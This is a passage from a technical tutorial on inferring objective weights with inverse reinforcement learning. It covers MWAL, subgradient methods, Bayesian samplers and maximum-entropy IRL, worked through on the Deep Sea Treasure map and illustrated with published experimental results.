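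The correct range is 1/6 to 1/5, so the update goes in the right direction but overshoots. At 0.123 the best trip is to 86, which is 26 units short and 5 steps quicker, and the next update raises x to 0.82. The weight keeps jumping until the seventeenth forward solve, counting the one at 0.4 as the first, when it happens to land at 0.180. The gaps are then zero, so x stops changing.

Syed and Schapire prevent such jumps by scaling the gap:

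Gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(Vᵢ − Dᵢ) + 2) / 4

Each step's reward on each objective is assumed to lie between −1 and 1, so a discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size and Gᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. A single update can therefore change the ratio of two weights by at most a factor of b. With N = 100, one update from x = 0.4 cannot take x below 0.374.

On the undiscounted treasure map, 1 − γ is zero, so it can't be used to scale the returns. Dividing both returns by 124, the largest total, scales them without changing the meaning of x. The update from x = 0.4 then gives 0.399. After 100 updates x has fallen only to 0.331, because the gap shrinks once the learner switches from 122 to 116. Planning a longer run means a larger N, which also brings b closer to 1 and offsets part of the benefit. From this starting point, x would take around 4,600 forward solves to reach 1/5.

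### Beating the demonstrator, and what that does to w

MWAL returns an equal mixture of the policies it found. Given enough demonstrations and forward solves, the mixture's return will, with high probability, be at least the demonstrator's return plus v* minus ε. Here v*, the value of the game, is the largest margin over the demonstrator that a mixture can guarantee under the least favourable weights, and it is never negative. Projection does not guarantee this margin, since a learner that matches a poor demonstrator's returns will perform about as poorly.

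The pilot who wastes two steps on the way to 112 collects 112 units in 15 steps. A learner that sails to 112 directly 60% of the time and to 116 otherwise averages 113.6 units in 13.4 steps. This is better by 1.6 on both objectives, so v* is 1.6. The opposing player's best choice is x = 1/5, which is also the value that minimises total violation for this trip.

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a driving simulator with three objectives, where speed counted as good and collisions and leaving the road counted as bad. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, having 1.1 per second. The projection method matched this speed and collision rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method copied this behaviour too, but MWAL drove at medium speed, had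 no collisions and never left the road.

MWAL's result is clearly better for building a good driver but worse for inferring preferences, because the second demonstrator wanted collisions and non-negative weights cannot express that. When Syed and Schapire ran MWAL with no demonstrator, its speed, collisions and off-road driving were the same as in the run with the second demonstrator. They recommend including a negated copy of each objective if the signs are in doubt. This forces v* to zero, and MWAL then mimics the demonstrator as projection does.

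### How many forward solves

Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of forward solves for projection grows with k ln k, while Syed and Schapire's bound for MWAL grows with ln k. If the tolerance is a tenth of the largest total a single objective can reach, D is estimated from sampled trajectories and every forward solve is exact, the papers' formulas for two objectives give bounds of about 5,400 solves for projection and 2,800 for MWAL. For 100 objectives, the bounds are about 424,000 and 18,700.

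These are worst-case bounds, and in practice the algorithms can need far fewer solves. The projection run on the treasure map took nine. In Abbeel and Ng's tests on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, projection converged slightly faster than the maximum-margin version over 30 iterations. The bounds still show that MWAL has a large advantage only when there are many objectives, and most work on inferring weights has two or three.

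The time each solve takes matters as much as the number of solves. On a small map, convex hull value iteration can compute the ten useful return vectors once, and each forward solve is then a lookup among ten entries. In a large environment, every solve is a complete training run, and each new demonstrator requires restarting the loop.

Noisy environments also need more data. For two objectives, with the same tolerance and a 95% guarantee, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 1,750 recorded trajectories.

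### From an apprentice to an estimate of the weights

Both algorithms produce w only as a by-product. To use them as estimators, an observer has to restrict w to non-negative entries that sum to 1 and choose one of the many values tried. The obvious choice is the w whose policy came closest to the demonstrator's returns. In the projection run, that choice gives 0.187, which is correct.

*Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) builds on inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weight of each objective from a recorded sequence of decisions. It then uses the weights to rank a set of Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies that no other policy beats on one objective without losing on another. This replaces the usual approach of questioning the decision-maker or asking for one-to-one comparisons.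 Ikenaga and Arai report that the method works on a standard multi-objective benchmark.

With linear weights, only a member of the convex coverage set can come first in such a ranking, so the trip to the treasure worth 74 on the original treasure map can't come first.

In environments with continuous states, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm can do the forward solves. MWAL suits this setting because each solve takes a lot of computation. In a continuous benchmark, MWAL with deep reinforcement learning estimated weights better than the projection method or Bayesian optimisation, a general-purpose search over candidate weights. Lu and colleagues later used both projection and MWAL as baselines for a model that predicts the weights directly.

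### Minimising the shortfall

The weight-choosing player in Syed and Schapire's game is minimising a quantity that one can also study without the game:

F(w) = max over policies π of w·V(π) − w·D

The demonstrator's shortfall from the best attainable weighted return is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal for w, and its smallest possible value is v*. The linear program that minimises total violation has the same objective but requires a list of the alternatives, whereas a forward solve finds the worst violation without that list.

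Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, prove that a simple descent method finds the minimum. Two facts make this possible. For a fixed policy the shortfall is linear in w, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so F has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. And if V is the return vector of the best policy for the current w, then V − D is a subgradient, the equivalent of a slope for functions with kinks. One forward solve therefore gives both the loss and a direction in which to correct w:

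w ← P(w − α(V − D))

Here α is the step size, and P returns the nearest vector with non-negative entries that sum to 1.

With two objectives, the update lowers x by α/2 times the difference between the treasure gap and the time gap. At x = 0.4 that difference is 10 − (−4) = 14, so a step size of 0.02 moves x to 0.26. The best trip is then to 116, with a difference of 5, so the next two updates give 0.21 and 0.16. At 0.16 the best trip is to 92, with a difference of −24, which takes x back to 0.40. The weight repeats this cycle forever and never enters the correct range. The best estimate in the cycle is 0.21, where F is only 0.05.

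Convergence to the exact minimum normally requires the steps to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without bound. Dividing 0.02 by the square root of the iteration number satisfies both conditions. From the same start, x then moves to 0.26, 0.225 and 0.196, and the fourth forward solve returns the trip to 112.

In a second paper, *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (2023), Kitaoka and Eto consider what a small loss implies about behaviour. Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal for some weights, they prove that the learner's weighted return comes to imitate the demonstrator's within a finite number of iterations.

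Imitating the actions is harder, because two different trips are equally good when the weights lie on a border between regions. Kitaoka and Eto's result on actions covers problems with a lexicographic order, which breaks ties by comparing the first objective, then the second, and so on.

A loss of zero is also less informative if one of the objectives never varies. Suppose the treasure map had a third objective that gave one point per episode whatever the submarine did. Putting all the weight on that objective would make every trip optimal, so F would be zero for any demonstrator. An analyst should remove such objectives before fitting the weights.

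Researchers in inverse optimisation, who infer the objectives behind recorded decisions of any kind, call F the suboptimality loss. *Exact Solution to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization of MILPs in Finite Time* (2024) applies the same descent idea to mixed integer linear programs, which are linear planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Its method reaches an exact explanation of the data in finitely many steps. One of its examples infers from work schedules how much the planner minds each job being late. *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) derives explicit limits on the number of steps when all the quantities are whole numbers. Each recorded situation requires its own forward solve at every step, so data from a pilot observed on 20 different maps would require 20 solves per step.

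Such exact results depend on demonstrations that are optimal for the true weights. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that with a suboptimal demonstrator, the loss is positive even at the true weights. A descent method can therefore work perfectly and still move away from the true weights, as the total-violation program did for the pilot who took 15 steps to reach 112. The paper proposes a different loss for finding weights whose best solutions outperform the recorded actions. Like MWAL, it aims to improve on the demonstrator's decisions rather than to find out what the demonstrator wanted.

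## Bayesian estimates of the weights

A demonstrator's mistakes can leave the exact method with no solution and can bias a loss-minimising method towards the wrong weights. Bayesian methods assign a probability to every weight vector, so a mistake makes some weights less plausible without ruling them out.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the approach for unknown reward tables, and it carries over directly to unknown weights. The analyst starts with a prior p(w), which expresses how plausible each weight vector is before any demonstration. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded actions if w were the true weights:

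P(a | s, w) = exp(βQ*(s, a; w)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b; w))

Here Q*(s, a; w) is the weighted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally for w afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The posterior p(w | data) is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of every recorded action, rescaled so that the total is 1.

The formula makes mistakes that lose more value less likely. For a pilot with x = 0.18 in the cell directly above the treasure worth 112, moving down is worth 0.1 more than moving right towards the treasure worth 116. The odds that the pilot moves down rather than right are 1.1 to 1 with β = 1, 1.6 to 1 with β = 5 and about 150 to 1 with β = 50. Doubling every weight would have the same effect as doubling β, so β has a separate meaning only because the weights sum to 1.

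The denominator also depends on w. Ramachandran and Amir write it as a normalising constant, while Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) writes it out in full. The difference matters because the numerator for a complete trip to 112, exp(β(125x − 13)), is largest at x = 1. An analyst who left out the denominator would therefore conclude that every pilot cares only about treasure.

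### Sampling from the posterior

With many unknown rewards, nobody can calculate the posterior at every point. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward vector on a fine grid and do a forward solve for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector.
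3. Calculate the current policy's Q-values under the proposal. If some other action now beats the policy's choice in any state, update the policy.
4. Move to the proposal with probability min(1, posterior of the proposal / posterior of the current vector). Otherwise stay, and return to step 2.

The posterior's normalizing constant cancels in the ratio, but the sampler still needs the Q-values. Computing them is the slow part, because Q* assumes the best continuation for the proposed weights. If the proposed weights lie in the same region as the current ones, the current policy is still optimal, and the sampler can get the new Q-values by applying the new weights to the policy's existing return vectors. If they lie in a different region, the sampler has to plan again. PolicyWalk starts from the old policy, which usually needs only a few corrections.

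Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One was a learning agent whose training they stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's reward estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value.

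### When only a few weights are unknown

Convex Deep Sea Treasure has one unknown weight, so an analyst can skip the random walk and evaluate the posterior on a grid. With a spacing of 0.01, two objectives require 101 grid points, three require 5,151 and four require 176,851. Grids are therefore practical for two or three objectives but soon become impractical with more.

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) used a grid of candidate weight vectors to infer how a human operator weighted grass, asphalt and mud when driving a ground robot. They preferred the grid to sampling because it avoids approximating integrals, and a small number of candidates performed well enough.

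Each grid point still needs Q-values, but one run of convex hull value iteration can supply them all, because Q*(s, a; w) is the largest weighted sum among the return vectors stored for s and a. Choi and Kim's program also reduces planning, but without computing everything in advance. It stores each policy it solves for, along with the region where that policy is optimal, and plans again only when a new vector falls outside all the stored regions.

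The standard prior for weights that sum to 1 is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

w₁^(α₁−1) · w₂^(α₂−1) · … · w_k^(α_k−1)

A larger αᵢ shifts belief towards objective i, and setting every αᵢ to 1 gives a uniform prior. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses the Dirichlet prior for a decision-maker's weights and updates it with the person's stated preferences. Ellis and colleagues use it when they know in advance which terrain matters more. Otherwise they use a uniform prior that excludes weight vectors with all entries equal, because such vectors make any set of demonstrations look reasonable. That exclusion would be a mistake on the treasure map, where x = 1/2 represents a definite preference.

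A uniform prior on the weights favours some trips over others, by an amount that depends on how the objectives are scaled. On the treasure map, it gives a 50% chance that the pilot's best trip is to the treasure worth 124 and a 3% chance that it is to the one worth 112. Dividing treasure by 124 and steps by 19, then putting a uniform prior on the new weights, changes these chances to 13% and 5%. With only one or two trips on record, the choice of scale can noticeably affect the estimate.

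### The treasure map under perfect and imperfect choice

If the prior on x is uniform and the pilot never errs, the posterior after one trip to 112 is uniform on [1/6, 1/5] and zero elsewhere. Further identical trips don't change it.

For a pilot who errs, the calculation is shortest if the pilot chooses among the ten efficient trips in a single decision at the start. The Q-value of each option is then the weighted value of the trip. With β = 5, a pilot whose true x is 0.18 sails to 112 in 54% of episodes, to 116 in 32% and to 92 in 11%. A grid calculation gives these posteriors:

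| Trips on record | Perfect choice | Most probable x, β = 5 | Mean x, β = 5 | Central 90%, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to 112 | 0.167 – 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.213 | 0.16 – 0.29 |
| Ten to 112 | 0.167 – 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.189 | 0.17 – 0.21 |
| One to 112, one to 34 | empty | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.08 – 0.12 |
| Ten to 112, one to 34 | empty | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.16 – 0.18 |

One trip now leaves a wide range of plausible x, with only 37% of the probability in the correct region. The range extends further upwards because 112 has fewer close alternatives at higher x. Just below 1/6, the trips to 92, 86 and 78 are all nearly as good, while just above 1/5 the only serious alternative is 116. With β = 1, the central 90% widens to 0.14–0.44, and the most probable x rises to 0.22, where the best trip is to 116.

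Repeated trips give more information about x, unlike under perfect choice. A pilot whose x was near a border would sometimes have picked the neighbouring treasure, so ten identical trips are evidence that x is away from the borders. The trips also suggest that the pilot is more reliable than the analyst assumed by setting β = 5. Even at the most probable x, a pilot with that β would make ten such trips in a row only about once in 400 attempts.

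The stray trip to 34 shifts the posterior but does not rule out every value of x. When it is one of two trips, the estimate is a compromise that fits neither, much like the answers from the linear programs. When it is one of eleven, the most probable x stays inside the region for 112, unlike the answer from either linear program. This estimate is sensible, but at x = 0.171 the model gives a trip to 34 a probability of a few in a trillion. Something other than small errors of judgement must therefore have caused that trip, and the softmax does not account for such causes.

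Trips with wasted steps require the move-by-move version of the likelihood. With β = 5, the move up and back down on the 15-step trip to 112 multiplies the likelihood by about 0.0001 for x between 0.1 and 0.2, and by about 0.0004 at x = 0.3. Rescaling cancels any factor shared by all weights, so the wasted steps shift probability only modestly towards pilots who don't mind delay.

### Choosing one answer from the posterior

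Planning eventually requires a single policy, and reporting may require a single weight vector. Ramachandran and Amir show that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. When the objectives are known, this policy can be found by averaging the weight vectors over the posterior and solving the forward problem once with the average.

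The proof relies on linearity. For a fixed policy π, the expected value of w·V(π) is the average w times V(π), so only the average w matters.

After one trip to 112 with β = 5, the mean x is 0.213, for which the best trip is to 116. The most probable x, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is 0.185, for which the best trip is to 112. The policy that is best on average therefore differs from the only observed behaviour. Going to 116 instead of 112 loses an impatient pilot little utility and gains a patient one more, but the average gain is only 0.07 units. Predicting the next trip calls for averaging the choice probabilities over the posterior instead, which gives 51% for 116 and 36% for 112.

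Choi and Kim regard this behaviour of the mean as a defect. In their example, five states form a chain with a reward of 1 at the right end and 0.1 at the left, and the demonstrator always tries to move right. The posterior mean falls outside the region of rewards that explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and the best policy under it returns to the left end from the first state. The MAP estimate reproduces the demonstrator's policy. They conclude that the mean does worse because it includes many rewards that contradict the data.

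In their larger experiment, they compared the two estimates in grid worlds with 36 to 256 unknown weights, using ten recorded trajectories each. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings, but the MAP estimate led to better policies in three of them. In the smallest setting, the MAP policy lost 0.13 in value and the mean's policy lost 1.38. With the correct Gaussian prior, MAP policies were better in all four. These results support using MAP to copy behaviour, but not as a general rule, since the treasure map with β = 1 shows that the most probable x can also fall outside the correct region.

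An observer can also use the posterior to be cautious. Ellis and colleagues measure how spread out the posterior is for each terrain's reward. If it is nearly flat, they assign the lowest allowed reward, and otherwise they use the posterior mean. In simulation, their robot completely avoided a dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios. This rule suits a robot that can take a detour, but it deliberately biases the estimate, so it shouldn't be used to describe what the operator wanted.

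### Narrowing the posterior with questions

A demonstration may provide little information about some trade-offs, and a well-chosen question can supply what is missing. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses recorded demonstrations to form an initial belief about the weights, then refines it by asking the person to compare trajectories.

After one trip to 112 with β = 5, the observer could ask whether the pilot prefers 112 units in 13 steps or 116 in 14. Under the posterior, the pilot has a 44% chance of choosing 112, so either answer is informative. If the pilot chooses 112, the mean x falls from 0.213 to 0.196, back into the correct region. Asking about the trips to 34 and 124 would be nearly useless, because almost every plausible x implies the same answer.

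In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) build such questions into an agent's training. Their method, multi-objective reinforced active learning, first learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It treats these functions as the objectives, sometimes alongside a hand-written one, and starts with a uniform prior over their weights. The agent then trains on the posterior mean weights while the program searches pairs of the agent's trajectories. It picks the pair for which even the less informative of the two possible answers should rule out the most weights. An expert says which trajectory they prefer, the program updates the posterior, and training continues with the new mean.

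The likelihood of an answer has the same exponential form as before, but compares complete trajectories:

P(first preferred | w) = exp(w·r₁) / (exp(w·r₁) + exp(w·r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total reward vectors of the two trajectories.

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds with simulated experts. In Emergency, the agent has 75 steps to rescue six people from a 6-by-6 grid, and it also earns reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher. The simulated expert put rescues first and used firefighting only to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 questions, an established method that learns one reward model from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps at the extinguisher. The comparison is uneven because MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and the hand-written reward.

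The second environment, Delivery, is a 16-by-16 grid where an agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, with breakable vases in the way. Peschl and colleagues varied the desired ratio of the three tasks and asked 25 questions per run. Most of the resulting policies came close to the requested ratio. Asking more questions steadily improved the match when the questions were chosen actively, but when they were chosen at random, 50 questions gave a worse result than 25. Actively chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

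These results measure behaviour and provide little evidence about whether MORAL recovers an expert's weights. The simulated expert in Delivery preferred whichever trajectory was closest to a target ratio, which is not a weighted sum, so there was no true w to recover. The objectives are also estimates, and an error in one can distort the weight estimated for it. Peschl and colleagues found that training a new agent on the learned rewards reduced performance, which suggests that the rewards partly depend on the agent used to learn them.

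Learned objectives did protect against a harmful preference in one test. The two experts both avoided vases, but the simulated respondent always preferred the trajectory that broke more of them. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both learned rewards penalised breakage and no non-negative combination of them could reward it.

### Faster samplers and variational methods

Research since 2024 has mainly reduced the cost of planning for each proposal. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a table of optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it in one step:

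r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max_b Q(s′, b)]

The rewards give the prior and the Q-values give the likelihood, so no forward solve is necessary. The calculation also has a usable gradient, which lets the sampler take longer steps towards plausible values. These are the seconds needed per effective sample, a count that corrects for successive samples resembling each other:

| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
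|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk is 320 times faster than the original and 24 times faster than the version with gradients. It is still slow on harder tasks. On three standard control problems, it took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL, a variational method from 2021, took 1 to 5 minutes.

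Variational methods fit a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the posterior instead of sampling from it. AVRIL is fast, but it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values and so understates the uncertainty. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present QVIRL, which fits a distribution to the Q-values themselves. On 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL's. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, policies based on the posterior mean scored 71 with QVIRL, 75 with ValueWalk and −22 with AVRIL. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels.

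Reliable uncertainty estimates matter most when the program uses them to choose what to ask next. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a variational method too unreliable for this and reran a sampler from scratch after every new demonstration. In the 2026 tests, where the program chose the starting states for up to 30 further demonstrations, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations.

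These savings apply mainly when the reward table is unknown. On the treasure map, ValueWalk would sample about 200 Q-values to learn one weight, and almost none of the tables it proposed would correspond to any weighted sum of treasure and time. Consistent with this, the 2025 work on active learning used ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward and the older PolicyWalk in a more structured environment. For two or three known objectives on a small map, a grid over the weights with precomputed return vectors is simpler than either method, and its only approximation is the grid spacing.

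## Maximum-entropy estimates of the weights

Many mixtures of the ten efficient trips have the same average returns, such as 112 units of treasure in 13.17 steps. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the most random of them, which also produces an estimate of the weights. In the most random mixture with this average, the agent sails to the treasure worth 116 in 44% of episodes, to the one worth 112 in 43% and elsewhere in the other 13%. The estimated treasure weight is 0.202.

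### From matched returns to trajectory probabilities

Entropy measures how random a probability distribution is. For a distribution P over trajectories τ it equals −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which is largest when all trajectories are equally likely. Let f(τ) be the return vector of trajectory τ and D the demonstrator's average return vector. The method maximises the entropy subject to two conditions:

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = D and Σ P(τ) = 1

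The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each condition, here a vector θ with one entry per objective and a single number η. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ))

The partition function Z sums over all trajectories. Two trajectories with the same weighted return are equally likely, and one extra unit of weighted return makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely. The multipliers act as weights, except that they need not sum to 1. Writing θ = βw splits them into a weight vector w and an inverse temperature β.

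The case for maximum randomness is that any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the observed returns don't support. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention a more formal argument, that the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest expected prediction loss if an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that match the data. This makes it a cautious predictor but isn't evidence that real demonstrators choose this way.

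### The gradient, and why there are no false maxima

Under this model, the average log-likelihood of the recorded trajectories is

L(θ) = θ·D − log Z(θ)

and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = D − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ)

which is the observed returns minus the returns that the model expects. Differentiating again gives minus the covariance matrix of the returns under the model. Since a variance cannot be negative, L never curves upwards in any direction. It is therefore concave, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a false maximum. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the same likelihood and gradient for weights on known features.

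Suppose a pilot with a weight of w = 0.22 on treasure and β = 10 chooses among the ten efficient trips in a single decision. The pilot averages 114.92 units in 13.73 steps. An analyst who starts from θ = (1.2, 4.8), that is, w = 0.20 and β = 6, expects 113.90 units in 13.48 steps. The gradient is (1.02, −0.25), so the treasure entry of θ should rise and the time entry should fall.

Moving in that direction soon gives about (1.44, 4.74), or w = 0.23 and β = 6.2, where the model predicts 112 and 116 in the right proportions. Its main remaining error is predicting a trip to 122 once in 375 episodes instead of once in 37,000. That error hardly affects the average returns, so the slope is now very gentle and the last correction to w takes many more steps.

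The method is closely related to minimising the demonstrator's shortfall. One can also write the negative log-likelihood as

−L(θ) = max over P of (θ·E[f] + entropy of P) − θ·D

Without the entropy term, this is β times the shortfall F(w), whose slope jumps at each border between weight regions. The entropy term makes the expected returns change smoothly with θ.

However, a perfect record, in which every trip goes to 112, has no finite estimate because the likelihood keeps rising as β grows. The best w is 0.185 at β = 5 and 0.174 at β = 50, and it approaches 0.172, the weight with the largest margin. Ziebart and colleagues describe a remedy that suits small logs, in which the observed returns are matched only within a tolerance. This adds a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each entry of θ. The penalty keeps the estimate finite, but it lowers β and can shift w.

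The estimate depends on the log only through its average, so the method cannot correct for an uninformative average. If the log is split evenly between the trips to 1 and to 124, no mixture of the ten trips with the same average length collects less treasure. The fit then drives both entries of θ towards minus infinity, as if the pilot disliked treasure and enjoyed delay. This can happen when the log combines two kinds of demonstrator, or when a single demonstrator's weights changed. Fitting each time window separately is one way to avoid it.

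### The backward and forward passes

Listing every trajectory is impossible on most maps, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the gradient in two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the episode and works out how attractive each action is. In a deterministic environment without discounting it repeats two updates:

Q(s, a) = θ·r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

This is soft value iteration. It differs from ordinary value iteration only in the second line, where the ordinary version takes the largest Q-value. The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and V at the starting state equals log Z.

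For the pilot with θ = (2.2, 7.8), moving down from the cell directly above 116, near the bottom of the treasure map, is worth 2.2 × 116 − 7.8 = 247.4, while moving right towards 122 is worth 237.2. The other actions add almost nothing to the best one, so the cell's soft value is also 247.4. In the neighbouring cell above 112, moving down is worth 238.6 and moving right is worth 247.4 − 7.8 = 239.6. That cell's soft value is 239.9, slightly more than the value of its best action, because its two best actions have similar values.

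These additions build up towards the start. The best trip has a weighted return of 146.0, but the starting cell's soft value is 151.5, because 219 equally short routes lead to 116 and another 48 lead to 112.

The forward pass begins with a probability of 1 at the starting cell and spreads it across the map one time step at a time, using the action probabilities from the backward pass. Adding up each cell's probabilities over all time steps gives the expected number of visits to that cell, and multiplying those by the rewards gives the expected returns. In the example, 28% of trips pass through the cell above 112, and 27% of those then turn down, so 7.5% of all trips end at 112. The expected returns are 115.7 units in 13.9 steps.

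Each gradient step needs both passes, which together take about as much computation as a forward solve. The sums can diverge if episodes have no time limit. With four moves per cell there are at most 4ⁿ trajectories of n steps, so Z must be finite when the time entry of θ exceeds ln 4, or 1.39. Below that, there may be so many long, wandering trajectories that their total weight is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this in practice with a large fixed time limit.

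### Reading the weights and β from the odds

An observer who has the policy's action probabilities can skip the gradient, because the two cells above 112 and 116 are enough. In the cell above 112, the logarithm of the odds of moving right rather than down is 1, and in the cell above 116 it is −10.2. Going on to 116 adds 4 units of treasure and 1 step, and going on from there to 122 adds 6 units and 3 steps. With θ₁ for treasure and θ₂ for time, this means

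4θ₁ − θ₂ = 1

6θ₁ − 3θ₂ = −10.2

The solution is θ₁ = 2.2 and θ₂ = 7.8. Since the weights sum to 1, β = θ₁ + θ₂ = 10, so w = θ₁/β = 0.22.

This works because the scale of θ affects a noisy demonstrator's behaviour. Doubling every entry would leave a perfect pilot's choices unchanged, but it would square the odds of a noisy pilot choosing one option over another. Similarly, Gleave and Toyer show that rescaling a reward preserves the perfectly optimal policy, but rescaling is not among the changes they list as preserving the soft one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that produces a given soft policy. These rewards differ only by potential shaping, which fixed objectives normally rule out.

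The value of β depends on the units. Dividing treasure by 124 and steps by 19 gives w = 0.65 and β = 421 for the same pilot. β is therefore a fair way to compare how careful two demonstrators are only if both fits use the same units.

A log is much less informative than the probabilities. Log-odds of −10.2 mean that the pilot turns towards 122 about once in 27,000 visits to that cell, so most logs contain no such turn. Suppose that, for the single-decision pilot, a log has 73 trips to 116, 27 to 112 and none to 122. The first equation still holds almost exactly, but it only requires β(5w − 1) to be about 1, which is true for w = 0.21 with β = 20, for w = 0.22 with β = 10 and for w = 0.24 with β = 5. Even the last pair predicts only one trip to 122 per hundred, and a log of 100 trips would contain none about a third of the time. The likelihood keeps rising, by tiny amounts, as w approaches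 0.20 and β grows without limit. Fixing β in advance, as Kim and colleagues do for each demonstrator in their maximum-entropy baseline, gives a definite answer, but the assumed β then largely determines w.

### How this differs from a softmax of optimal values

Unlike the Q* in the Bayesian likelihood, the soft values of the maximum-entropy model also count how many good continuations an action leaves open.

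Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The softmax of Q* gives the two possible first steps equal probability, so the separate path gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. These softmax probabilities change for the return journey from B to A, although the paths are the same. The most rewarding policy may not be the most probable one under the softmax model.

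On the treasure map, the same weights and the same β lead to very different predictions:

| Choice model (w = 0.22, β = 10) | Trips to 112 | Trips to 116 |
|---|---|---|
| One decision among the ten trips | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Maximum entropy over all routes | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Softmax of Q* at every move | 2.8% | 97.2% |

In both of the last two models, the pilot turns down 27% of the time in the cell above 112, but the models differ in how often the pilot reaches that cell. Under the softmax of Q*, the pilot is equally likely to move right or down in each of the cells above it, since both moves still allow a perfect trip to 116. The pilot must therefore choose down in every one of those cells to reach the bottom of the column, which happens on only 10% of trips. Under the maximum-entropy model, all the equally short routes are equally likely, and 28% of trips pass through the cell.

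The choice of model therefore affects the estimated weights. If the pilot follows the maximum-entropy model over all routes, but an analyst treats each trip as a single choice among ten options, the analyst would mistake the effect of the extra routes to 116 for a stronger preference for treasure and estimate w at 0.244 instead of 0.22.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on real drivers, using GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 known features described each route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After training on 20% of the usable trips, they predicted the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points:

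| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax of Q* | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The gain in predicting the most likely route is modest. The gain in log-probability is larger, as the model made the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as likely on average. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues summed only over a fixed class of reasonably good routes, so these probabilities depend partly on how they chose that class. They expressed the fitted weights in seconds of driving, such as a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment. This makes the weights easy to interpret, but nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the test supports the model's predictions more than its weights.

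### Random transitions and causal entropy

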